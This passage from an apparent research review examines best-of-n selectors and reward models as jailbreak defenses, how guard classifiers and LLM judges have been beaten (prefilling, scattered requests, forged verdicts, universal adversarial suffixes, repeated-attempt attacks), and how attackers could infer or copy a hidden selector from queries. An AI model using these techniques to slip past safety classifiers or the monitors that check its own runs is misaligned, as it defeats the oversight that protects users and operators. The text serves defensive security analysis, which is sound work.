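Selecting among outputs can also defend against jailbreaks. If a jailbreak succeeds on most samples but not all, an operator can draw several and return the one that looks safest. Three studies found that this helps, at least against attacks that don't adapt to the defense.

The largest reductions in attack success come from *Saffron-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested a prefilling attack. In this attack, the attacker writes the first few words of a harmful answer and lets the generator continue. This requires an interface that lets the user write part of the reply, which ordinary chat apps don't offer. The generator was Llama 3 8B, and the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 scored the candidates for safety. Best-of-n cut the attack's success rate from 89.7% to 58.2% on one set of harmful requests and from 66.0% to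 28.5% on another.

Qiu and colleagues did better by choosing safe continuations while the model was still writing its answer. Scoring every possible next token separately would be slow, so they trained a model to predict all the scores at once. Using as much computation as best-of-n, this method cut attack success to 40.9% and 17.5%. A wider search reduced the first figure to 33.6%. The method also excludes any token that never appeared in the scorer's training data, because the scorer is unreliable on such tokens. This might also block some of the stranger adversarial text, although the researchers didn't test it for this purpose.

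The attacker in these experiments used the same prefilled words whether or not the system had a selector. Only ten tokens were prefilled, and the system generated at most 32 more. The results are therefore good evidence that ranking helps a generator recover from a bad start, but weak evidence about an attacker who knows that a safety scorer will check the answer.

*Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* (Du, Wei and colleagues, 2025) ranks candidates with a small network that reads the generator's internal activity instead of only the finished text. Given one safe and one harmful answer, the network picked the safe one 88% to 90% of the time on average across three benchmarks. A small reward model based on GPT-2 did so 45% to 62% of the time. The gains were smaller when the network chose among real outputs under jailbreak attacks.

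| Benchmark | Safe choices without the ranker | Safe choices with it |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 68.5% | 73.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.6% | 39.0% |
| SorryBench | 65.3% | 76.7% |

The way the researchers built the pairs may partly explain the difference. They identified safe answers by words such as "sorry" and "unable", and harmful ones by words such as "sure" and "certainly". A ranker could do well on these pairs by recognising the tone of a refusal, without judging what the answer contains. If so, a harmful answer in an apologetic tone might get past it. Du and colleagues don't describe an attacker who tries this, but they acknowledge that the method relies on a varied set of candidates, which RefDiv takes away. The ranker left accuracy on maths problems almost unchanged, so an operator wouldn't lose much by using it.

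Only the third study, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), includes an attacker who reacts to the system's answers. It examines small models that learned to reason about safety from larger ones. When these models gave unsafe answers, their internal activity stayed closer to that of the original model from before the safety training. The selector therefore draws eight candidates and returns the one whose activity differs most from the original model's. On three fixed collections of harmful prompts, this lowered the attack success rate by 28%, 31% and 35% relative to a single sample. Choosing one of the eight at random made almost no difference, so the gain came from the ranking. The selector also lowered scores on two tests of general ability by 8% and 11%.

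Pathmanathan and Huang then used a jailbreak in which another language model reads each reply and rewrites its prompt, for up to eight rounds. The safety training had already cut this attack's success rate from 88% to 68% on a Llama model and from 68% to 18% on a Qwen model. Adding the selector lowered the Llama rate to 66% and left the Qwen rate at 18%. Pathmanathan and Huang rightly present this as evidence that the selector doesn't undo the benefits of training, but it also means that nearly all of the protection against this attacker came from the training.

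Part of the explanation may be that a persistent attacker can try several times. Suppose a jailbreak works on 20% of requests and safety ranking reduces that by 30%, to 14%. Over eight independent tries, the chance of at least one success falls only from 83% to 70%. A reduction measured on a fixed list of prompts, with one try each, will therefore overstate the protection against someone who keeps trying.

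Even this attacker knew nothing about the selector beyond the replies it let through. Someone who knew that the operator used Llama Guard, a public model, could search in private for harmful answers that it scores as safe, then look for a prompt that makes the generator write them. None of the three experiments included such an attacker.

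## What do jailbreaks of guard models and classifiers show about reward models?

Guard models have already faced the kind of attacker missing from most experiments on selectors: someone who sees only whether an attempt worked, adapts, and keeps trying. Applying those results to reward models takes an argument by analogy, which has four premises:

1. Guard models and reward models are both learned scorers of text, and a determined attacker can find text that a learned scorer gets wrong.
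2. Both face opponents who adapt when an attempt fails.
3. Both reveal their decisions to those opponents.
4. Attackers have beaten guard models whose developers worked much harder on security than developers of reward models usually do.

If all of this is true, an attacker can probably beat a reward model in a live selector too, and at a lower cost.

The two kinds of scorer are very similar. One classifier described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculates the probability that a text is harmful like this:

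P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is a list of features computed from the text, w·x is their weighted sum, and b is a constant. The system acts on the text if the result exceeds a cutoff. A reward model's score is typically a weighted sum of the same kind, and the Bradley–Terry formula applies the same function to the difference between two such scores. A guard model therefore works much like a reward model that compares every text with one fixed alternative. Llama Guard 3 and the Skywork reward model that leads RewardBench 2 also both started as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

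It is less certain that reward models face the same attackers as guard models. A reward model that ranks candidate outputs by safety obstructs the same people as a guard model does. One that ranks them by helpfulness is less of an obstacle, so fewer people have a reason to study it, though a shop that wants the AI to recommend it might.

Reward models also reveal less to attackers than guard models do. When a guard model blocks a request, the attacker learns how it labelled a text they wrote. In best-of-n sampling, the user sees only the selected output, so each decision is harder to interpret.

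Jailbreaks of guard models and classifiers are useful evidence about reward models in two cases where almost no direct evidence exists, when attackers see only the reward model's decisions and when developers have trained it hard against attack. This evidence isn't needed for attackers who have the weights or can read the scores, because researchers have already fooled reward models directly under those conditions.

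### The best-defended classifiers

Anthropic's work is the strongest evidence that a learned filter can withstand determined attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers that guard a chat model. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. The developers write a constitution, which describes harmful and permissible kinds of content, and use it to generate many training examples. When a new threat appears, they can edit the constitution and generate more examples.

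Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on most questions in a given field. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with the system. Over seven days, four of them got harmful answers to the eight target questions, and the contest produced only one universal jailbreak.

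That version of the system needed 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to reduce the computing it needed, but first they looked for attacks it missed and found two kinds. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking text, so the input classifier didn't recognise it. Others got the model to disguise its answer, so the output classifier, which read the answer without the prompt, couldn't tell what it meant.

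Such tricks get past the filter, but they also make the guarded model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two of these attacks. The researchers don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces the model's performance less.

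The remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with its prompt. Reward models usually have this protection already, since they also take the prompt as input.

The final system adds a first stage that uses little compute and monitors the guarded model's internal activity during every exchange. This stage sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Paid testers attacked four versions. They reported a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

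| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Internal activity, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

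These rates are very low, but they are based on few events. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 2.8 per 100,000, which is higher than the rate measured for the oldest system. The three newer systems combined had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, so the new designs are probably better, but the ranking among them is uncertain. The comparison is also uneven because the systems guarded different models and the bounty rules and questions changed.

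Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found none in the two-stage system either, but experts outside the bounty programme later found one, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A contest that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore good evidence that the system resists attackers like the participants, but weaker evidence that it resists better-equipped ones.

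Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute got past the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier guarding GPT-5 using only the information that each query was blocked or allowed. The attacks took about 660,000 and 800,000 queries, respectively, from accounts exempt from bans.

### The same attacks on different judges

Results from separate studies are hard to compare because each uses its own attacks and definition of success. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by sending the same attacks to three kinds of judge in October 2026: five general language models acting as judges, two guard models, and Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe AI.

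Jev is a typed decision model that outputs probabilities instead of text. A developer gives it a question in advance with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a message is a jailbreak attempt, and for each text it returns a probability for every answer. It is a useful middle case because it turns text directly into numbers, as a reward model does, but answers whatever question the developer writes, whereas a reward model always predicts preference.

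The researchers tried 50 attack variants, mostly on 100 cases each. In the table, a text "gets through" if the judge flagged it at first but passed it once the attack was added. Each softened request kept the harmful request and added a sentence asking only for a general explanation. The forged verdicts were fields that marked the email as approved by an earlier check.

| Test | Jev | Two GPT judges | Three GLM judges |
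|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged, no attack | 79% | 79–81% | 81–89% |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | 27% | 15–17% | 9–12% |
| Softened harmful requests that get through | 9% | 54–56% | 15–28% |
| Phishing emails flagged, no attack | 62% | 61–64% | 77–81% |
| Phishing emails with two forged verdicts that get through | 29% | 28–33% | 8–11% |

No judge was the most robust at everything. Jev resisted softened requests far better than the GPT judges, but it also flagged more harmless requests than any other judge. Strictness may explain both results. The GPT judges' 54–56% may look worse than it is, because a softened request asks only for a general explanation and passing it isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers also didn't check what a chatbot would have answered.

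Forged verdicts never got a harmful request past Jev, but the most effective ones got 19% to 29% of phishing emails through. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. A judge can moderate a request by checking it against a list of hazards, but to recognise phishing it has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together, and a claimed verdict may have more influence when no other evidence is decisive. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single judgement-based task and on the 62 emails that Jev had caught. With so few emails, the true rate behind the 29% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 40%.

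Building a model specifically for safety didn't make it robust. A single false statement about an email's purpose made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught, the highest attack success rate in the study. The same statement had no effect on Jev, and it made Prompt Guard 2, a model trained to detect injected instructions, flag more of them. These results cast doubt on any prediction about which particular text would fool a reward model, but they support the more general claim that each learned scorer has its own weaknesses, which depend on its training.

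Li and colleagues also tried a short adaptive search that added phrases one at a time, with at most eight queries per request. It got 5 of 50 requests past Jev when the attacker could see the probabilities, and 4 of 50 when the attacker saw only the decisions. Against GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded 11 times with the probabilities and 14 times without them. Hiding the probabilities gave no measurable protection, although successful searches on Jev took a median of six queries instead of four. But with so few queries and only nine phrases to choose from, the search had little opportunity to use the probabilities.

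### One suffix for many documents

A longer search did much better against Jev. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) began with common prompt injections, such as instructions to ignore the question or copies of Jev's own answer format. None of these changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests on emails, so someone who stopped there would have called the model secure.

They then ran an automated search that used Jev's probabilities to gradually improve a suffix at the end of the document. The suffix could be at most 32 tokens and could never name the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same. When the search built a separate suffix for each document, it reversed 58 of 180 confident, correct answers. Each search used up to 2,000 queries, which took about two minutes and cost about ten cents for an email.

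The more worrying result was that a single suffix could work on many documents. For each of nine datasets, the researchers used ten documents to search for one suffix, then added it to other documents not used in the search. The suffixes reversed Jev's answer on 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%), with success rates ranging from 10% to 67% across datasets. No answers were reversed when the documents had no suffix or had a neutral note instead.

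Each search tried up to 5,000 suffixes and tested each one on ten documents, for a total of up to 50,000 queries. These would cost about $2.50 at the price reported for emails. The attacker can then use the suffix on new documents without sending any more queries.

Some suffixes also worked on other questions. The best one came from a search on scientific papers, where the question was about computer science. It reversed 90% to 100% of answers on five other datasets, including one where Jev judged whether a news story was about sport. The average reversal rate across all 72 pairings was 18%. In a test closer to AI safety, a suffix made Jev classify 9 of 30 unsafe agent runs as safe, but on a second collection of runs the attack succeeded only once in 30.

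These results cast some doubt on the idea that Jev is secure when it has a clear rule to apply, because it got a fairly clear question wrong: whether a news story is about sport. In both studies, Jev resisted most fixed attacks. The studies differ mainly in how long the attacker searched, which matters as much here as it did in the attacks on reward models.

The search depended on visible probabilities, so its results apply most directly to selectors whose scores users can read. It also required the attacker to write part of the text being judged. A web page's author could do that if a system ranked web pages, but a chatbot user couldn't do it directly.

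### Four differences between guard models and reward models

Reward models are easier to attack than classifiers because of their training data. To train its classifiers, Anthropic generates examples of the content it wants to block, alters them to imitate evasion, and adds large pools of harmless text to limit false alarms. A reward model usually learns from pairs of fairly ordinary answers. This does little to teach it to score strange or deliberately deceptive text correctly, which is why gibberish could outscore GPT-5. A developer who discovers a new kind of attack on a reward model also has to collect or construct new comparisons, because there is no written policy to edit.

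Best-of-n selection is harder to attack through the prompt than a guard model with a fixed cutoff, because it compares candidates with each other. A suffix that raises the score of any text may get that text past the cutoff, but it hardly changes the ranking if every candidate contains it.

This advantage disappears if the operator uses the reward model as a threshold filter, and may even become a disadvantage. Reward scores aren't comparable between prompts, so an attacker can look for prompts on which the cutoff is lenient.

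Attacks on a best-of-n selector are also harder to detect. A trial-and-error attack on a guard model produces thousands of blocked requests, which an operator who monitors accounts can notice. A best-of-n selector always returns an answer, so failed attacks look like ordinary use unless the operator records something other than blocked requests.

The lack of a written policy probably makes reward models easier to attack, though the evidence is thin. A reward model has to weigh truth, usefulness, tone, length and safety to pick the better answer, which is more like recognising phishing than checking a list of hazards. If Li and colleagues are right about why forged verdicts worked on phishing, misleading claims inside an answer should affect reward models too. The wide scope also makes reward models harder to test. Anthropic's testers attacked classifiers that covered only chemical, biological,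 radiological and nuclear weapons, while a reward model also has to judge recipes, legal advice and computer code, which its developer can't all test as thoroughly.

Guard classifiers and reward models differ most clearly in their adversarial training. Anthropic's researchers have repeatedly paid people to break their classifiers, studied the successful attacks and redesigned the system. In the studies described earlier, researchers retrained reward models on automatically generated examples. An operator who picks a reward model from a public leaderboard is therefore probably getting one that no persistent human attacker has tried to break.

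The analogy with guard models and classifiers is strong for a reward model that filters by threshold, because all four differences favour the attacker or are neutral. It is weaker for best-of-n, where the attacker's output must beat rival candidates and the attacker cannot see the ones that lose. Both make the attack harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Why a small miss rate grows with repeated attempts

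Developers usually report how often a defence stops a single attempt, but an attacker who can try again needs only one success. Researchers call these repeated attempts best-of-N jailbreaking. The attacker does the sampling by sending N versions of a request, and the operator's selector may not be involved.

The arithmetic is the same as for a rare answer in a candidate pool. If p is the chance that one attempt at a particular request succeeds, then for a whole collection of requests:

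Success after N attempts = average over requests of [1 − (1 − p)^N]

Because requests differ in difficulty, the chance of success over repeated attempts has to be calculated for each request before averaging across requests. Suppose two filters each stop 99% of attempts on average. If every request has a 1% chance of getting past the first filter on each attempt, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed for about 63% of requests. If one request in 100 always gets past the second filter and the rest never do, the figure stays at 1% no matter how often the attacker tries.

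A defence that stops more single attempts can still fail on more behaviours when attackers keep trying. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which attackers made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful behaviours. One defence, SAGE, instructs the chat model to assess each request before answering it, within the same reply. On a Gemma model, it stopped 99.8% of single attempts, but the attackers eventually succeeded with 12 of the 100 behaviours. Llama Guard 3, used as a separate filter, stopped 95.6% of single attempts, and the attackers succeeded with 10 behaviours.

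By the formula, if misses had been spread evenly, about 18 behaviours would have got past SAGE and about 99 past Llama Guard. Llama Guard's misses must therefore have been concentrated in a few behaviours that got through repeatedly.

The researchers attribute SAGE's weakness to how it produces its verdict. The chat model writes the verdict as part of its reply, with some randomness, so the verdict can change when an attacker repeats the same request. A separate classifier normally gives an unchanged request the same verdict each time, so the attacker has to change the text to get another chance. On a Llama model, attackers got 13 behaviours past a classifier filter when they repeated one fixed version of each request and 57 when they varied the wording.

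Zhang and colleagues recommend separating the safety check from the answer, though they didn't measure how much this would slow responses or increase wrongful refusals. On the Llama model, their strongest attack on SAGE succeeded with 67 behaviours, but they judged that only 24 of these produced specific, usable information.

A selector with a conventional reward model lies between these two designs. The reward model gives the same text the same score every time, but the generator writes new candidates for every request, so someone who resends an unchanged prompt gets another chance that a bad candidate is selected. An LLM judge adds more randomness. In tests by Li and colleagues, the LLM judges changed about 5% to 9% of their decisions on requests when given exactly the same input again, while Jev changed 1%.

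Predicting what happens after thousands of attempts is harder. Hughes and colleagues, who introduced best-of-N jailbreaking in 2024, reported that success follows a power law with a fixed exponent, which would let a developer extrapolate from a small test. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) found instead that the exponent changes as the number of attempts grows. Biroli's statistical model gives each request its own difficulty and uses a few numbers to describe how difficulty varies across requests. Fitted to 100 variations per request, the model predicted success rates for up to 10,000.

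Those experiments used small open models, and most added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do. Still, to predict how well a selector will withstand a persistent attacker, an operator has to repeat each test prompt many times and examine each prompt's results separately.

### The laboratories' filters in late 2026

Large laboratories now mostly filter in stages to keep costs down. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage is a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation concerns a dangerous topic such as biology, and only conversations on such topics go to a more expensive check. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak attempt. In a month-long trial ending on 1 January 2026, Anthropic's two-stage system flagged one in 2,000 requests in real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

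On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

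That passage refers to misuse classifiers in general, so it isn't evidence that attackers had broken the system from January. It does show that how reliable a filter must be depends on how much the model could help an attacker. A filter that misses one harmful request in 100,000 may be adequate for a model that can give little help, but not for one that can give a lot. Likewise, if an operator upgrades the generator but keeps the old selector, each of the selector's mistakes can do more harm, even if it makes no more of them than before.

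## What can repeated queries reveal about the selector?

An attacker who can't download the selector or read its scores can still send requests and record the responses. How quickly they learn about the selector depends mostly on what each response reveals.

### How much one response reveals

Information theory uses bits to measure how much a response reveals about the selector. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. The table shows the most bits that a single response can reveal on average.

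| What the attacker sees | With 4 candidates | With 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| A score for one text, shown as a whole percentage | 6.7 bits | 6.7 bits |
| All the candidates, and which one won | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Only the returned answer | 0.92 bits | 2.65 bits |
| Only whether the system blocked a text | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A choice among n visible candidates has n possible results, so it reveals at most log₂ n bits. The figures for a single returned answer come from a limit that Beirami and colleagues prove on how far best-of-n can move a system away from its generator's ordinary behaviour:

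average evidence per answer ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

On average, the evidence that an answer came from best-of-n rather than from a single sample is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. For four candidates, this is 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits. Earlier papers treated the formula as exact, but it is only an upper limit, and it is nearly exact when every possible output is rare. The same limit applies to what an answer reveals about which reward model chose it, because the average information about an unknown selector can't exceed the average KL divergence between its outputs and any fixed reference, such as the generator. A choice among four visible candidates could reveal up to 2 bits, so hiding the three losers removes more than half of that maximum.

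A filter's decision to block or allow a request usually reveals much less than one bit. If the filter blocks 1% of ordinary requests, an attacker can nearly always guess the result, so each decision reveals only about 0.08 bits on average. Attackers can get closer to a full bit by writing texts that the filter is about equally likely to block or allow.

For example, suppose an attacker wants to rank 100 known answers to one prompt from best to worst. There are 100! possible orders, so the full ranking contains about 525 bits of information. An attacker who can read scores needs 100 requests, one per answer. An attacker who sees four candidates at a time and the winner needs at least 263, and one who sees only the returned answer needs at least 572. A fixed filter can't reveal the full order through any number of requests, because it only sorts the answers into two groups.

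A real attacker would need far more requests than these minimums. In best-of-n, the candidates come from the generator rather than the attacker, so most responses only confirm what the attacker could already have guessed.

### Working backwards from how often an answer appears

An attacker who sees only returned answers can still estimate how the selector ranks a particular one, by comparing how often it appears with how often the generator writes it. For a rare output, the best-of-n formula simplifies to:

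observed frequency / ordinary frequency ≈ n·F^(n−1)

F is the share of the generator's samples that score no higher than the output. Solving for it gives:

F ≈ (ratio / n)^(1/(n−1))

Suppose the system draws four candidates and returns an answer three times as often as the generator produces it. Then F is the cube root of 3/4, or about 0.91, so the selector scores this answer in the top 9% of the generator's samples.

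The attacker must know n to get this figure. A wrong guess at n matters less for answers that selection clearly favours than for other answers.

| Observed frequency compared with ordinary | F if n = 4 | F if n = 16 | F if n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 91% | 89% | 95% |
| Equal | 63% | 83% | 94% |
| Half | 50% | 79% | 93% |

The attacker can rank answers to the same prompt by score without knowing n, because a higher ratio always means a higher score. The ratios also put a lower limit on n, because best-of-n can multiply an output's frequency by at most n. A reliably measured ratio of 10 therefore means the system draws at least ten candidates.

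It is harder to measure how often the generator produces a given feature before selection. If the operator uses an open model, the attacker can sample from it privately, but the samples are only comparable if the attacker copies the operator's hidden instructions and settings. For example, if those instructions make tables three times as common, an attacker who doesn't know about the instructions would attribute the increase to the selector.

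Filters can mislead the attacker in a similar way. If a system resamples until an answer passes, and half of all samples pass, every passing answer becomes twice as common. An attacker who mistakes this system for best-of-4 would infer from that ratio that the answer is in the top 21%. The attacker could notice the mistake by checking several answers, since the filter makes all passing answers more common by the same factor.

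Answers rarely repeat word for word unless they are very short, so the attacker has to count features instead, such as whether an answer contains a table or recommends a certain shop. The formula then gives a kind of average for the answers with that feature, weighted towards the highest-scoring ones. For instance, if half the answers that mention a shop score at the very top and half at the very bottom, best-of-4 selection makes mentions of the shop twice as common. The attacker would wrongly infer that these answers rank about 21% of the way down from the top.

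Rare features also require many requests and samples. Suppose a feature appears in one of every 1,000 generator samples, and selection makes it three times as common. The attacker needs about 33,000 live requests and 100,000 private samples to see it 100 times in each. Even then, the 95% range for its rank runs from the top 0.4% to the top 17%. A feature that appears in a tenth of samples would need a hundredth as many, so this method is mainly useful for learning a selector's preferences about common features.

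### Recognising a public reward model

An attacker needs much less information to check whether the operator uses a particular public reward model. Picking one model out of 100 candidates takes 6.6 bits. At 0.92 bits per answer, the attacker needs at least eight answers from a best-of-4 system, compared with tens of thousands to measure one rare feature.

An attacker who suspects that the selector uses a particular reward model could score each returned answer with that model and see where it ranks among ordinary samples from the generator. If the model chose the answer from four candidates, the answer should beat 80% of those samples on average. If the model's scores are unrelated to the selector's, the average should be 50%. With 20 answers, chance alone would rarely move the average by more than about 13 percentage points, so the 30-point difference would be clear.

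A similar reward model would also give an average above 50%, so telling two similar models apart takes more requests. But the attacker may not need to tell them apart, because a high average already means that the public model predicts many of the selector's ordinary choices, even if the selector is a retrained version of it. The test also needs ordinary samples from the generator, so it works best against an operator who built the whole system from public parts.

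### What choices can't reveal

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. A selector that scores three answers 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0 always makes the same choices as one that scores them 50, 3 and 2.9. The attacker can't tell these two selectors apart with any number of requests, and so can't learn the scale of the scores.

Best-of-n choices also don't reveal an offset added to the scores of all answers to a prompt. Someone who only wants to predict the winner doesn't need the offset, but without it, a copy built from these choices can't predict which answers a threshold filter would block.

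*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls a reward function partially identifiable, or ambiguous, when another reward function would produce the same feedback. This ambiguity goes beyond the scale and offset of the scores. An attacker sees the selector's choices on a limited number of prompts, and many scoring rules could match all of those choices but differ on other prompts.

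An attacker can learn more from repeated queries when the selection is random. In soft best-of-n, a candidate with score r wins with probability proportional to e^(λr), where the operator sets λ. If the attacker sees the same two answers compete many times and one wins 73% of the time, the gap between their scores is about 1/λ. Ordinary best-of-n would pick the same winner every time, so the attacker couldn't learn the size of the gap. Soft best-of-n is a precaution against reward hacking, but it can make the selector easier to copy. An attacker who doesn't know λ still can't recover the overall scale of the scores.

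*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows more generally that when choices follow this kind of formula, a complete set of choice probabilities determines the total score of every sequence up to one added constant, but not necessarily the rewards for individual steps. Someone who watches a process reward model choose between an agent's attempts could therefore learn how the totals compare without learning how the model scored each step. Since a selector compares only answers to the same prompt, each prompt would also have its own unknown constant.

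*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that more varied observations can remove some of this ambiguity. If an observer sees an agent that acts partly at random pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, the observer can recover that reward up to a constant. A chatbot user can vary the prompt but usually can't change the rest of the environment, and the selection step in ordinary best-of-n has no randomness to exploit.

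### Recovering a reward from a trained model

Developers often train the generator on a reward model before they release it, which gives attackers another route. Inverse reinforcement learning is the name for methods that work back from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. In the usual kind of training, the developer balances reward against staying close to the original model, and the ideal result satisfies:

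R(answer) = β · ln(probability after training / probability before) + a constant for the prompt

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. As with best-of-n, the attacker compares how common an answer is before and after the reward model's influence. After training, this comparison gives information about the gaps between scores, whereas best-of-n gives only their ranks. The constant for each prompt remains unknown, as does the scale if the attacker doesn't know β.

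Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) show most clearly how close such a copy can get. In *IR³*, they trained Llama models using five known reward models, so they could compare each copy with its original. Their method trains a new scoring model to pick out the trained Llama's answer from among four answers by the untrained one. All five answers respond to the same prompt, so the unknown constant cancels.

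The copies agreed with the originals on 84% to 88% of pairs, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. Of the answers in each copy's top-scoring tenth, 89% to 93% were also in the original's top tenth. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, and further data added little.

These are strong results for a method that uses only sampled text, but it needs samples from the model both before and after alignment training. Developers of open models often publish both versions, while users of a commercial chatbot normally get only the finished one. The copy approximates the reward used to train the generator, so it helps an attacker against the selector only if the operator uses the same or a similar reward model for both.

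In principle, the method should also work directly on best-of-n. An attacker could train a scoring model to tell returned answers from ordinary samples, and the answers easiest to recognise would be the ones the selector ranks highest. Beigi and colleagues tested the method only on trained models, so its performance on a live selector has yet to be measured.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) give an example of the missing scale in *Insights from the Inverse*. They trained two small language models to avoid toxic text, then recovered rewards from them. Their procedure produced a different reward model after each of 60 rounds. Eight of these reward models separated toxic from harmless sentences about equally well but scored them very differently, with some mostly rewarding harmless text and others mostly penalising toxic text.

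The best recovered models classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly, slightly better than the reward models they were meant to copy. This helps someone who wants a toxicity detector, but someone who wants to exploit the original's mistakes could be misled, because wherever the copy is right and the original is wrong, the copy has failed to reproduce an error. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to narrow down the possible rewards by focusing on failures instead of treating every pair of answers alike.

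In *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explicitly present this kind of recovery as an attack. They started with the answers that an aligned 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave to harmful prompts. They trained a proxy reward model to score these answers above those of a second Llama model, which had no safety training, while training the second model to write answers that the proxy scored highly. As the second model improved, the proxy had to find subtler differences between the two models' answers. The proxy had 1 billion parameters, but they trained only its final scoring layer, and the whole process took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

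Whether this recovers the reward behind Llama's safety training is much less certain. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is inherently ambiguous, since many rewards explain the same answers. They choose one using a standard principle that favours the least specific explanation, but that doesn't make it the right one. As evidence, they show that the proxy gives high scores to safe answers and low scores to harmful ones, but any decent safety classifier would do the same. They also show that the second model became less harmful during training. Unlike Beigi and colleagues, they didn't have the original reward to compare against, so their results support only the weaker claim that an attacker can quickly build a scorer whose standard of safety roughly matches the aligned model's.

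### What did the guardrail study copy?

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to copy the safety rules of live products. The attack targeted ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, and the paper reports a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in fees. The paper's method and measurements suggest that this result does not mean anyone can cheaply copy a hidden filter.

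The copy began as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In each round, it answered a batch of prompts, and the researchers asked the commercial chatbot to mark the answers from 0 to 6. Up to half of the marks depended on how close the answer was to what the chatbot would have written. The researchers used the marks to train the copy, found the prompts on which it still differed most from the chatbot, and used those to generate new prompts for the next round.

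So the marks came from the chatbot's language model, following a marking scheme the researchers had written. A separate guard model, if the company ran one, could have blocked or altered a reply, but it would not have produced a mark out of six. Yao and colleagues can still call what they tested a "guardrail", because they use the word to include safety behaviour that developers train into the language model. But the experiment doesn't isolate an external filter, so its results are little evidence of how easily someone could copy one.

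DeepSeek and Qwen3 both have versions with published weights, which anyone can run without the companies' filters. If those versions gave the same marks as the live services, the marks would contain no trace of a separate filter, but the study reports no such comparison.

The researchers measured rule matching with multiple-choice questions about nine areas of ethics and philosophy. Llama might already have agreed with ChatGPT on many of these before being trained to copy ChatGPT, and without knowing how many, it's hard to tell from the headline figure how much the copy learned. Agreement about ethics also doesn't mean that the copy refuses the same requests. Llama Guard rated the copies' answers to hostile prompts as clearly more toxic than the originals'.

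| System | Jailbreak prompts: original | Jailbreak prompts: copy | Injection prompts: original | Injection prompts: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On jailbreak prompts, the ChatGPT copy's answers were eight times as toxic as ChatGPT's. The copies were much closer to the originals on prompt injections, where GPT-4o, which also rated the answers, scored the ChatGPT copy as slightly less toxic than ChatGPT (0.470 compared with 0.528).

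The study does reveal a weakness in selectors that use an LLM judge. If an operator uses a commercial model as the hidden judge, anyone with an account can ask that model to score as many texts as they like. Their scores will differ somewhat from the selector's because they don't know the operator's instructions to the judge. But they can still estimate the scores behind a selector that was supposed to show only its decisions, and the operator never sees their requests.

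### What theory predicts about the cost of copying

An attacker who can choose each query learns much faster than one who can only watch ordinary traffic. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) analyses the attack as active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples get labelled.

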